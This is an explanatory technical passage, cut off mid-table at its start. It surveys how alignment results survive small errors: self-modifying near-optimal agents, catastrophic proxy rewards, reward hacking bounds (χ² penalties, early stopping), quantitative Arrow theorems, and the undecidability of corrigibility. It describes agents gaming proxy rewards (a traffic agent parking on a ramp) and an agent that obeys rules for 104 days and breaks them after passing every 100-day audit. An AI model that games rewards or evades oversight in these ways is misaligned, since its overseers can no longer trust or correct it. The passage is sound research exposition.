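| Its utility function | Off by at most ε at every step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.4 out of 20 |
| Its beliefs about the world | Within ε of the true probabilities in total variation, in every situation | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 6.4 out of 20 |
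| Its discount factor | γ is below the correct factor γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), with k = 1/log₂(1/γ) | 3.8 out of 25, if γ* is 0.96 |

The values of ε are not comparable across rows, because ε is an amount of total utility in the first row, an amount per step in the second, and a probability in the third.

The loss grows with time only when choices are imperfect. Suppose the delivery cart can now always be on time, so that a perfect cart earns 1 a day, or 20 in discounted total, and let ε be 0.1. Each day's policy determines the next day's. The first 104 policies deliver the goods, and all later ones leave the cart in the depot. Discounted to day 1, everything from day 105 onwards is worth only 0.95¹⁰⁴ × 20, or about 0.096, so the initial policy is 0.1-optimal. On day 50 the cart's future is worth about 1.2 less than it could be, and on day 105 the loss is the full 20.

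No 0.1-optimal cart can do much worse than this one. A loss of L from day t onwards counts as γ^(t−1) × L on day 1. That is at most ε, so L is at most ε/γ^(t−1), a bound that grows exponentially with t because of the discounting.

Making the agent more nearly optimal delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If ε is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the cart can stop on day 150 instead of day 105. The conclusion that the agent never deteriorates therefore holds only if the agent is exactly optimal. The weaker conclusion that it deteriorates little in its first year survives small departures from optimality, but only very small ones. To guarantee a loss below 1 on day 365, the cart would have to start within about 8 billionths of optimal.

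The bound also holds only on average over possible outcomes. In an example adapted from one by Tětek and colleagues, the cart sees a signal on day 1 with probability 0.005, and if it does, it never delivers again. It then loses 19, but the expected loss is 0.095, so the cart is still 0.1-optimal at the start.

A cart that cannot modify itself could also have a fixed policy of stopping work on day 105, and it would be just as close to optimal on day 1. Tětek and colleagues exclude this by requiring an ordinary ε-optimal agent to be within ε of the best in every situation, whereas their theorem on self-modification requires this only at the start. If every successor also had to be ε-optimal when it took over, the loss would never exceed ε. The ability to self-modify undermines our reason for expecting an agent to stay ε-optimal. A decision procedure that makes small errors may go on making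 small ones, but one of those errors can be the choice of a successor that makes large ones.

It also matters why the agent discounts. If its designers really care 0.95 times as much about tomorrow as about today, they lose at most ε. Tětek and colleagues worry about the case they think more likely, where designers care about the long run and discount only to make planning feasible.

Imperfect knowledge has a milder effect because the agent still optimises perfectly by its own criteria. It judges its successors with the same slightly wrong utility function, beliefs or discount factor, so Everitt's theorem applies when plans are valued as the agent values them. If its utility function is off by at most ε per step, it misjudges the value of any plan by at most ε/(1 − γ). The plan it ranks highest is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the plan that is actually best.

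A loss that does not grow can still be large. Suppose the cart can drive carefully, with no risk, or roughly, with a 2% chance each day of wrecking itself for good. It believes that both styles carry a 1% risk, so it has no reason to drive carefully. Its beliefs are within 0.01 of the truth, but if it drives roughly, it loses 5.8 of a possible 20. At an error of 0.05, the bound rises to 19.5, which guarantees almost nothing. Impatience can cause as large a loss. An agent with γ = 0.95 prefers full reward for 14 days and nothing afterwards, which it values at 10.2, to nothing for 14 days and full reward for ever afterwards, which it values at 9.8. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the first option is worth 13 and the second 87.

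These three results are still stable, because the loss shrinks to zero as the error does. When all four imperfections occur together, the total bound is the sum of the separate bounds, and the part due to imperfect choices is still the only part that grows.

Tětek and colleagues also show that, for two kinds of knowledge error, large losses don't require an unlucky pattern of errors. If each error in the utility function is randomly +ε or −ε, an agent that breaks ties badly can still have an expected loss of a quarter of the worst-case amount. With random errors in beliefs, the loss can be at least a sixteenth of the worst-case amount. They have no such result for imperfect choices, where the counterexample is a hand-built sequence of policies that work for a fixed time and then stop. They say that not every nearly optimal agent will do this badly.

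Tětek and colleagues list further limits of their model. Its agent can switch to any available policy at any time, and no human can correct it. The agent changes itself through special actions, as if there were a clear boundary between it and the world. Errors have a strict upper limit, though it might be more realistic to allow rare large errors. The agent also has no explicit knowledge of its own unreliability, and such knowledge might make it more reluctant to tamper with itself. They expect many realistic models to show the same long-run growth, but present this as an intuition that needs checking.

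### A catastrophic proxy at every level of accuracy

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an agent that optimises the world for an imperfect copy of human values. Each state of the world is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1. A continuous function f gives the state's value to humans, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and another function g gives its value to the agent. Training guarantees that, for states drawn from some sampling distribution, f and g differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. As the agent then optimises more strongly, probability concentrates where g is highest. They call g *catastrophic* if the expected human value falls to 0 in the limit, whatever the starting distribution and method of optimisation.

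They prove that for every f and all positive α and β, however small, there is a catastrophic g that meets the guarantee. They construct g by copying f almost everywhere and adding a thin spike at the worst state.

For example, take a world with one coordinate, f(x) = x, and uniform sampling, and let α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. Let g(x) = 0.995x for x above 0.001, so that g stays below 1 there. At x = 0, g equals 1. It falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.0005, then rises to rejoin 0.995x at x = 0.001. The two functions differ by more than 0.01 only for x below 0.0005, which is less than one state in 2,000. But g has its unique maximum at x = 0, which is the worst state under f.

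The harm appears only under strong optimisation. Suppose the agent makes the probability of each state proportional to e^(k·g(x)), where k is its optimising power. The expected human value is about 0.93 at k = 1,000 and about 0.08 at k = 2,000. The two parts of the distribution are equally probable near k = 1,520, and making the spike ten times thinner raises that figure only to about 1,980. Human value therefore improves over a wide range of k before it collapses, and a much stricter test delays the collapse only a little, as a smaller ε did for the cart.

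Relaxing α and β separately shows which one destroys the conclusion. If g were within α of f at every state, the state that maximises g would have a human value of at least 1 − 2α, by the same argument that bounded the loss from a wrong utility function. Small errors in the size of the values are therefore harmless. The damage comes from β, which allows g to be completely wrong about a few states. This premise limits the error only on average, and a powerful optimiser seeks out rare states that barely affect the average.

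Cross and colleagues also treat worlds with finitely many states, where f and g are guaranteed to disagree on at most a share β of the states. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and so four settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the states, yet it will cause the crash. If humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β permits even one disagreement. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so ruling out such a proxy would require β to be below 1/1,024, which means f and g must agree on every state.

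Perfect states give some protection against a catastrophic proxy, because such a proxy has to rank a bad state above every good one and so must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the bad one. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, and humans distinguished at least three levels of value, the proxy would have to be wrong about 101 settings, or nearly 10%. The tolerance α removes this protection in the continuous world, because g can lower every perfect state to 0.995 without counting as wrong.

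Structural stability rules out thin spikes by taking slopes into account. The spike in our example has a slope of 2,000. If we knew that g was never steeper than 10, its peak at x = 0 would make it differ from f by more than 0.01 on at least 9% of the states, and a test with β = 0.001 would reject it. A limit on steepness helps less as the number of coordinates grows. If there are ten coordinates and f is the largest of them, a spike that falls no faster than 10 per unit of the largest coordinate can occupy as little as 0.09¹⁰ of the box, or about one part in 30 billion.

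Cross and colleagues concede that their proxy is "not particularly natural". They expect most natural proxies that satisfy a strict condition to be well aligned, and they state that their theorem does not show how often training produces a catastrophic one. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might yield. An obvious choice is one that favours simple functions, but how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, so the estimate could be almost anything. The theorem refutes any argument that a high rate of agreement alone makes unlimited optimisation safe, but it gives no reason to think that a given trained model contains a spike.

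### Impossibility theorems

Impossibility proofs need this check as much as positive results do, because they also rest on assumptions. If an impossibility disappears once we accept a tiny error, it may not be an obstacle in practice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting is a good test case. Voters rank three or more candidates, and a rule decides which candidate in each pair society prefers. Arrow assumed that the rule follows any unanimous preference and that society's choice between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Only a dictatorship meets both conditions without ever producing a cycle, in which society prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

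For a rule with no dictator, this guarantees only that at least one combination of rankings leads to a cycle. With three candidates and n voters there are 6ⁿ combinations, so with ten voters the guarantee covers one combination in 60 million. If a fair rule produced cycles that rarely, Arrow's theorem would have little practical importance.

No such rule exists if voters pick their rankings independently and uniformly at random. Gil Kalai proved in 2002 that if a rule for three candidates produces a cycle with probability below ε, it must agree with a dictatorship except with probability Kε, where K is a constant. His proof applies only to balanced rules, under which each candidate in a pair wins exactly half the time. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed this restriction. He showed that if a rule for three candidates produces a cycle with probability below exp(−C/ε²¹),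 where C is a constant, it agrees, except with probability 9ε, with a rule that has a dictator or that always ranks a particular candidate first or last. The bound does not depend on the number of voters, so Arrow's conclusion survives even in huge elections.

The bound is very small, since at ε = 0.1 the exponent is −C × 10²¹. Mossel expected the true dependence to be some fixed power of ε. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) then gave a tight version of the result for general rules. But *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011), which uses a bound proportional to ε³ to study when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, notes that the constant in front is "extremely low". For comparison, majority vote on each pair produces a cycle about 8.8% of the time in large elections with three candidates.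 These theorems establish that Arrow's result is stable, but their numbers are of little use for predicting how often a real rule will fail.

Real voters also influence one another. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, model this with a number that sets how strongly all voters tend to agree, where 0 means full independence. Under majority voting, the probability of a cycle falls from 8.8% at 0 to 3.9% at 0.5 and reaches zero at 0.75. Below 0.75, every rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and is not close to one of the undesirable rules has at least some fixed probability of a cycle, however many voters there are. Above 0.75, the probability of a cycle under majority voting shrinks exponentially in the number of voters. In this model, the theorem's conclusion therefore survives departures from voter independence until the number reaches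 0.75. Koehler and Mossel also study voters who influence each other only in pairs, and in that case the theorem holds however strong the influence is.

All these theorems assume exact independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they also apply indirectly to rules that are only approximately independent. Suppose a rule never produces a cycle, and its outcome differs from that of some exactly independent rule with probability η. The independent rule then produces cycles with probability at most η. If η is small enough, Mossel's theorem implies that the independent rule is close to an undesirable one, so the original rule is too. The margin for independence is therefore positive. When many voters choose at random, it is also at most about 0.088, as shown by the rule that follows the majority on every pair but uses alphabetical order whenever the majorities form a cycle. This rule never produces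 a cycle and is far from a dictatorship, and it differs from pairwise majority, which is exactly independent, with probability only about 0.088.

The outcome is different for a negative result about AI oversight. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers an agent that an attacker has modified arbitrarily. He proves that no program can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown by humans. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Given any program P, we can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else in the meantime, and violates corrigibility if P halts. A method that could always tell whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could therefore also tell whether any program halts.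 Nayebi shows that current oversight protocols, such as debate between AI systems, do not remove this obstacle.

This theorem depends on the words "ever" and "every". If we ask only whether a violation can occur within the next H steps, and each step involves a limited amount of computation, we can in principle check every possible course of events. The impossibility therefore disappears for any finite horizon, but the number of histories to check grows exponentially with H. With two actions and two observations per step, there are about a million possible histories of 10 steps and about 10³⁰ of 50.

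Nayebi also claims that a randomised procedure can do the finite check in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is hard to accept because his condition requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent could draw random inputs and misbehave only if they solve a logic puzzle. A fast check for zero probability would then quickly reveal whether any such puzzle has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Sampling can support the weaker claim that violations are rare. If 3,000 independent runs of H steps show no violation, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation in such a run is below about 0.1%.

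Even a perfect check covers only the period it was set for. An agent that behaves like the self-modifying cart, following the rules for 104 days and breaking them on day 105, will pass every 100-day audit.

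## Deriving a bound that contains the size of the error

When a search for nearby counterexamples finds none, the usual next step is to redo the original proof with an error allowed in each premise and track how those errors affect the conclusion. For example, an agent that perfectly optimises the *true reward*, the one its designers care about, trivially does as well as possible. The version with an error bounds how much true reward the agent loses when the reward it optimises, the *proxy reward*, is slightly wrong.

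### An error that is small everywhere

Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every action in every situation. Write J(π) for the discounted total of true reward under a policy π, and J̃(π) for the total of proxy reward. The two totals differ by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second and so on, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̃ the best policy for the proxy. Then:

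- J(π*) ≤ J̃(π*) + ε/(1 − γ), because the two totals are this close for any policy;
- J̃(π*) ≤ J̃(π̃), because π̃ is the best policy for the proxy;
- J̃(π̃) ≤ J(π̃) + ε/(1 − γ), for the same reason as in the first line.

Together these give J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ), the bound we used earlier for a self-modifying agent with a slightly wrong utility function. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the regret is at most 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and at most 2 when γ = 0.99. An agent can earn at most 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the bound is 2% of the maximum in both.

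No bound smaller than 2ε follows from the premise. Suppose the delivery cart can unload at either of two bays, whose true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 a day, and the proxy reward is 0.50 for both, so ε is 0.01. Always using the worse bay is optimal under the proxy, but it loses 0.02 a day, which is 2ε.

We can tighten the 2ε bound if we know the spread of the errors, which is the largest error minus the smallest, counting underestimates as negative. A proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks policies correctly, so only differences between errors matter. We can therefore shift the proxy by a constant until its largest overestimate equals its largest underestimate. Each is then half the spread, so we can replace 2ε with the spread.

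Two percent of the maximum sounds harmless, but the maximum may be far more than any policy can earn. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a small environment in which this matters. It has three states:

- a common state with reward 0, which the agent can try to leave but succeeds in leaving with only a small probability p per step;
- an instrumental goal with reward −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
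- a terminal goal with a large reward M, from which the agent always returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and p be 0.001. The best policy always tries to move on. It spends almost all its time in the common state and earns an average of p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p), or about 0.099 per step. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is 1 instead of −1 and is correct elsewhere. The error is 2 in a single state, while rewards span a range of 101. Staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of 1 per step and moving on earns about 0.10, so the best policy for the proxy is the worst policy for the true reward. The bound holds, but it allows a loss of 2 per step when the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1 per step, so it excludes no policy in this environment.

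Marklund and colleagues work with long-run averages. Discounting instead shows how the harm depends on the horizon. An agent that starts from the instrumental goal with γ = 0.99 plans about 100 steps ahead. Staying there forever is worth 100 in proxy reward and always moving on is worth about 110, so the agent moves on and the error does no harm. With the same error but γ = 0.999, the agent plans about 1,000 steps ahead. Staying is then worth 1,000 and moving on about 201, so the agent stays, and its true total is −1,000 instead of 197.

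Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on one source of error, treating a means as an end. The *value* of a state is the reward an optimal agent can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. People often choose options for their value, and a program that learns rewards from their choices can mistake that value for reward. Marklund and colleagues therefore consider proxies that weight value by β and true reward by 1 − β. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy for the proxy is the worst for the true reward when M is large enough and p is small enough.

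With our numbers, a β of about 1.1% is enough. The threshold is roughly 1/M + p, so each of these environments has a positive margin, but no single margin works for all of them.

Their theorem covers only this example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of this kind. However, they cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent was trained on a learned reward to play Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

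### When is a proxy unhackable?

Bounding the error at every state is a strong requirement. We could instead require only that improving the proxy never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies such that the first earns more than the second under one reward function and less under the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

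In their example, a robot cleans some of the rooms in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable.

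The second proxy becomes hackable too if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly always so. If two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies that includes every small random variation of some policy, then either they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits, so both totals are linear functions of the visit counts. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls, and some of the small variations lie in that direction.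 Considering only policies that do well under the proxy does not help.

A very small error in the proxy can therefore make the pair hackable. Suppose the proxy is correct for the attic and bedroom but gives the kitchen 0.999 instead of 1. A policy that cleans only the attic with probability 0.9995, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns more proxy reward than one that always cleans only the kitchen, but 0.0005 less true reward, so the pair is hackable.

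One way to avoid the impossibility is to consider fewer policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, every reward function has another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had overlooked, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The paper also extends the impossibility to agents that plan with a wrong model of the environment instead of a wrong reward. It then allows a tolerance ε and derives a planning horizon within which the agent is safe at that tolerance.

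*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the optimal policy for the learned reward and a reference policy. This leaves only the question of whether training made things worse, which can have a useful quantitative answer.

### Replacing the definition with a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before it is trained on a reward. Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlates with what they want in familiar behaviour, so the paper measures a proxy's quality by r, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true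 reward than the base policy.

To derive their guarantee, we first standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. We can then write

Z̃ = rZ + W,

where W is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. It has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².

Averaging both sides over what a new policy does gives G̃ = rG + w, where G̃ and G are the increases in the proxy and the true reward, measured in standard deviations, and w is the new policy's average of W. The danger is that w accounts for most of the proxy's gain.

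How large w can be depends on how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each situation and action, take the ratio of the new policy's visits to the base policy's, subtract 1 and square the result. The average of this under the base policy is the *χ² divergence*. Since W averages 0 under the base policy, w equals the base policy's average of (ratio − 1) × W. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares, so w is at most √χ² × √(1 − r²). Therefore

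G ≥ (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

Suppose training has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. The right-hand side is positive as long as χ² is below 1.5²/(1 − r²), which is about 11.8 for r = 0.9 and 3.0 for r = 0.5. A policy that keeps only a fraction q of the base policy's behaviour, and does it 1/q times as often, has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. A divergence of 3 therefore corresponds to keeping a quarter of the behaviour, and 11.8 to about a thirteenth.

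A proxy gain of 1.5 also requires a χ² divergence of at least 1.5², or 2.25, whatever the correlation. With r = 0.5, the useful range of divergence is therefore only 2.25 to 3.0, and the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.4 standard deviations. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.94.

The guarantee is pessimistic for well-behaved errors. If the two rewards are jointly normal with r = 0.5, and we keep the quarter of behaviour with the highest proxy reward, the proxy rises by 1.27 standard deviations and the true reward by 0.64. The bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.46. But when errors are not well behaved, a policy that favours each action in proportion to its W can raise the proxy by 1.5 at exactly the threshold divergence without raising the true reward.

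The result limits how much worse the new policy can be than the base policy, but doesn't directly compare it with the best possible policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any r below 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the most we can guarantee is that the new policy is no worse than the base policy. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

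### Why low training error is not enough

Developers usually fit a reward model to examples and check its average error on similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction δ of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − δ. A reward model is therefore a highly correlated proxy if its training error is small and stays small on new samples from the base policy.

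A proxy that correlates closely with the true reward can still lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose half of a language model's answers to a question are good, with true reward 1, and half are bad, with true reward 0. The proxy is correct except on one bad answer, which the model gives one time in 10,000 and which has a proxy reward of 2. The mean squared error is 0.0004, or 0.16% of the true reward's variance, so the correlation r is above 0.998. But the policy that maximises the proxy always gives this bad answer, so its true reward is 0, compared with 0.5 for the base policy and 1 for the best policy.

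The correlation bound covers this case. The χ² divergence is 9,999, and the bound allows the true reward to fall by 1.0 standard deviation, which is how far it falls. As with Cross and colleagues' thin spikes, making the bad answer rarer reduces the average error but not the harm, so we also have to limit how far the policy moves.

For a fixed base policy, a low enough mean squared error does guarantee a small loss. If every possible answer has probability at least q and the mean squared error is m, then the error on any single answer is at most √(m/q), and by the first bound in this section the loss is at most 2√(m/q). To keep the loss below 0.1 in our example, m would have to be 1,600 times smaller. For real language models, m would have to be impractically small. Even if each word of a 100-word answer had a one-in-two chance, the whole answer would have a probability below 10⁻³⁰, and q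 can be no larger than that.

Measuring r has the same weakness. If we draw 1,000 answers from the base policy and have experts grade them, there is a 90% chance that the bad answer isn't among them. In that case we would find a perfect correlation, and the bound would appear to allow unlimited optimisation. Errors this extreme may be unusual, but we have to measure whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

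### Penalising distance from the base policy

The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty of λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. This differs in two ways from the usual practice with language models, which penalises the KL divergence between the new policy's choices and the base policy's.

First, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For the policy that always gives the rare bad answer, the KL divergence is 9.2, while the χ² divergence is 9,999.

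Second, small changes in choices can build up. An agent that leaves a safe state with probability 2% per step instead of 1% makes nearly the same choices, but it stays there for an average of 50 steps instead of 100. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, within a very general class of penalties based only on the choices in each state, none can guarantee against reward hacking in every environment. They therefore compare how often the policies visit each state. For a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

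They tested this in four simulated environments and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the true reward depends on commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the agent learned to park a car on the motorway ramp, so that motorway traffic could go fast while everybody behind the parked car waited. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

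| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
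| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

The χ² penalty beat the base policy everywhere. For insulin, it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but for the pandemic it closed only 11%.

These experiments support the method more than they test the bound. To check that the proxies were correlated with the true rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues sampled situations and actions from the base policy and computed both rewards, which they could do because the simulators contain the true one. For the language model, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. They tried a range of penalty strengths instead of calculating the penalty from r. The table shows each method at its best strength as judged by the true reward, a choice that a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't make.

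In the traffic simulation, the best strength for the χ² penalty on visits was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, the value the formula recommends for r = 0.98. At a quarter of that strength, the true reward fell to about −54 thousand.

They also had to estimate χ² from samples, and they dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end to keep training stable. This is understandable, but the most dangerous departures from the base policy produce extreme values. If a policy spends 0.5% of its time in states that the base policy visits one time in a million, those states alone add about 25 to the χ² divergence, and the trimmed estimate may leave them out entirely.

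### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another approach is to stop training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow in the same space. They remove the part of each arrow that no change of policy can affect, then measure the angle between two arrows. The STARC distance we used for the courier is the sine of half this angle. The learner that misread her carelessness had a distance of 0.36, which corresponds to an angle of about 42°.

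Suppose we know that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If a training step moves the policy in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward is at most φ + θ away from that direction. If φ + θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises along with the proxy. If it is more than 90°, the step lowers some reward function within θ of the proxy, which could be the true reward. We can check that a step is safe by computing the proxy gain per unit of distance, which must be more than sin θ times the greatest possible rate. This threshold is 17% of the greatest rate when θ is 10°, and 67% when θ is 42°.

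Laidlaw and colleagues' condition has the same form. It requires the proxy gain divided by √χ² to exceed √(1 − r²), which is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r. Their distance, √χ², gives extra weight to behaviour that is rare under the base policy, and they measure it from the base policy, not the previous step.

The geometry also explains why the true reward often rises at first and falls later. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat sides. Training starts by moving in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When training reaches a side, it has to slide along that side, in a direction further from the proxy. Suppose the true reward is 42° from the proxy and the side deflects training by 60°. If the deflection is away from the true reward, the angle between training's direction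 and the true reward becomes 102°, and the true reward starts to fall although the proxy is still rising at half its greatest rate. If the deflection is towards the true reward, that angle is 18° and the true reward rises faster than before.

Karwowski and colleagues recommend stopping at the first step whose rate of proxy gain falls below the threshold. In the example, the rate is 50% and the threshold is 67%, so we stop in both cases. Stopping avoids a loss in the first case and gives up a large gain in the second. If training always follows the steepest route, the rate never recovers, so no later step would pass either.

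Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping on gridworlds and other small artificial environments, where they knew both rewards. Without it, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. Early stopping prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. That is a large loss when about four runs in five had no drop to prevent, and they recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The guarantee also holds only if the θ we assume is at least as large as the true angle. An overestimate only makes us stop sooner.

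The regret that remains when training stops also has a bound. With both rewards scaled to length 1, it is at most D − d cos θ, where D is the greatest distance between any two policies' visit counts and d is the distance between the first policy's and the last's. When θ is 0, the proxy is perfect and training can run until it finds the best policy, but the bound is still D − d, which is zero only if the first and last policies are as far apart as any two policies can be. Unlike 2ε/(1 − γ), this bound need not shrink to zero as the error does.

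## Condition numbers: how much a result amplifies error

The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) multiplies an error in the reward by 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ is 0.99. In numerical analysis, the study of computing with inexact numbers, the standard measure of such amplification is the *condition number*. Alan Turing introduced the term in 1948 for a measure of how strongly a system of linear equations amplifies errors in its data. It now usually means the largest factor by which a problem can amplify a small relative error in its input.

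### Two nearly parallel lines

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution (1, 1). If 2.001 becomes 2.002, the solution becomes (0, 2). The right-hand sides form a vector of length 2.83, which has changed by 0.001, or 0.035%. The solution, a vector of length 1.41, has changed by 1.41, or 100%, so the relative error has grown by a factor of about 2,830. This happens because the equations describe two almost parallel lines, and a slight shift of one line moves the crossing point a long way.

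The worst possible factor is the condition number, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix of coefficients stretches any vector, divided by the least. The matrix roughly doubles the length of (1, 1), which becomes (2, 2.001), and stretches no vector much more. It shrinks (1.0005, −1) to (0.0005, −0.0005), about 1/2,000 of its length, and shrinks no vector more. The condition number is therefore about 4,000. We get this full amplification if we lower the first constant by 0.0005 and raise the second by 0.0005. The solution moves as far as before, but the change in the data is smaller.

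A matrix is *singular* if it sends some nonzero vector to zero. The equations then have either no solution or infinitely many. The size of a matrix here means the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. By a classical theorem, the size of the smallest change that makes a matrix singular, divided by the size of the matrix, equals the reciprocal of the condition number. Our matrix has size 2, so it is 0.0005 from a singular one. Changing each of the four coefficients by about 0.00025 is enough to make it singular. Changing only the 1.001 to 1 also works, but that change is twice as large.

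The claim "these equations have exactly one solution" therefore has a margin of 0.0005, which we can calculate without searching for counterexamples. Control engineers' gain and phase margins are also distances to failure.

James Demmel extended this idea in 1987 to other problems, including finding the roots of polynomials. He related a problem's condition number to its distance from the nearest *ill-posed* problem, where sensitivity becomes infinite. The condition number is not always simply the reciprocal of this distance. For example, the quadratic x² − 2x + 1 is ill-posed because its two roots coincide. Lowering its constant term by d changes the roots to 1 ± √d, and a further small change in the constant term then moves each root by about 1/(2√d) times as much. This factor is about 0.7 at d = 0.5 and 50 at d = 0.0001.

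In the 1990s James Renegar applied the idea to linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. He defined the condition number as the size of the data divided by the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem, and used it to bound the running time of algorithms. The definition also works for yes-or-no conclusions, such as whether any point satisfies the constraints, because it doesn't require measuring an error in the output.

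Reward inference has an ill-posed case as well, the courier who is indifferent between the two roads.

### The right answer to a nearby problem

James Wilkinson popularised judging a computed answer by its *backward error* rather than by its distance from the true answer. The backward error is how much we would have to change the problem to make the computed answer exactly right.

If a program returns (0, 2) for our original equations, its answer is wrong by 100%. But (0, 2) is the exact solution when 2.001 becomes 2.002, so the relative backward error is only 0.035%. The error in the answer is at most about the condition number times the backward error. A large error can therefore come from a bad method, which has a large backward error, or from a sensitive problem, which has a large condition number. If the constants came from measurements accurate to 0.001, we have no reason to prefer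 (1, 1) to (0, 2), so a better program would not help.

Skalse and Abate's condition for inverse reinforcement learning has the same form. In effect, it requires the person's behaviour to have a small backward error, measured in rewards.

### When random noise removes the worst case

Some problems are very sensitive only when their numbers satisfy an exact relation. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced *smoothed analysis*, which adds a little random noise to the worst possible input and measures the average result. They used it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice although it takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems. With slight noise in the data, the expected number of steps for a version of the method grows only polynomially.

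Noise also improves the conditioning of our two equations. If we add independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.01 to the four coefficients, the condition number is typically about 300 and exceeds 4,000 only about 4% of the time.

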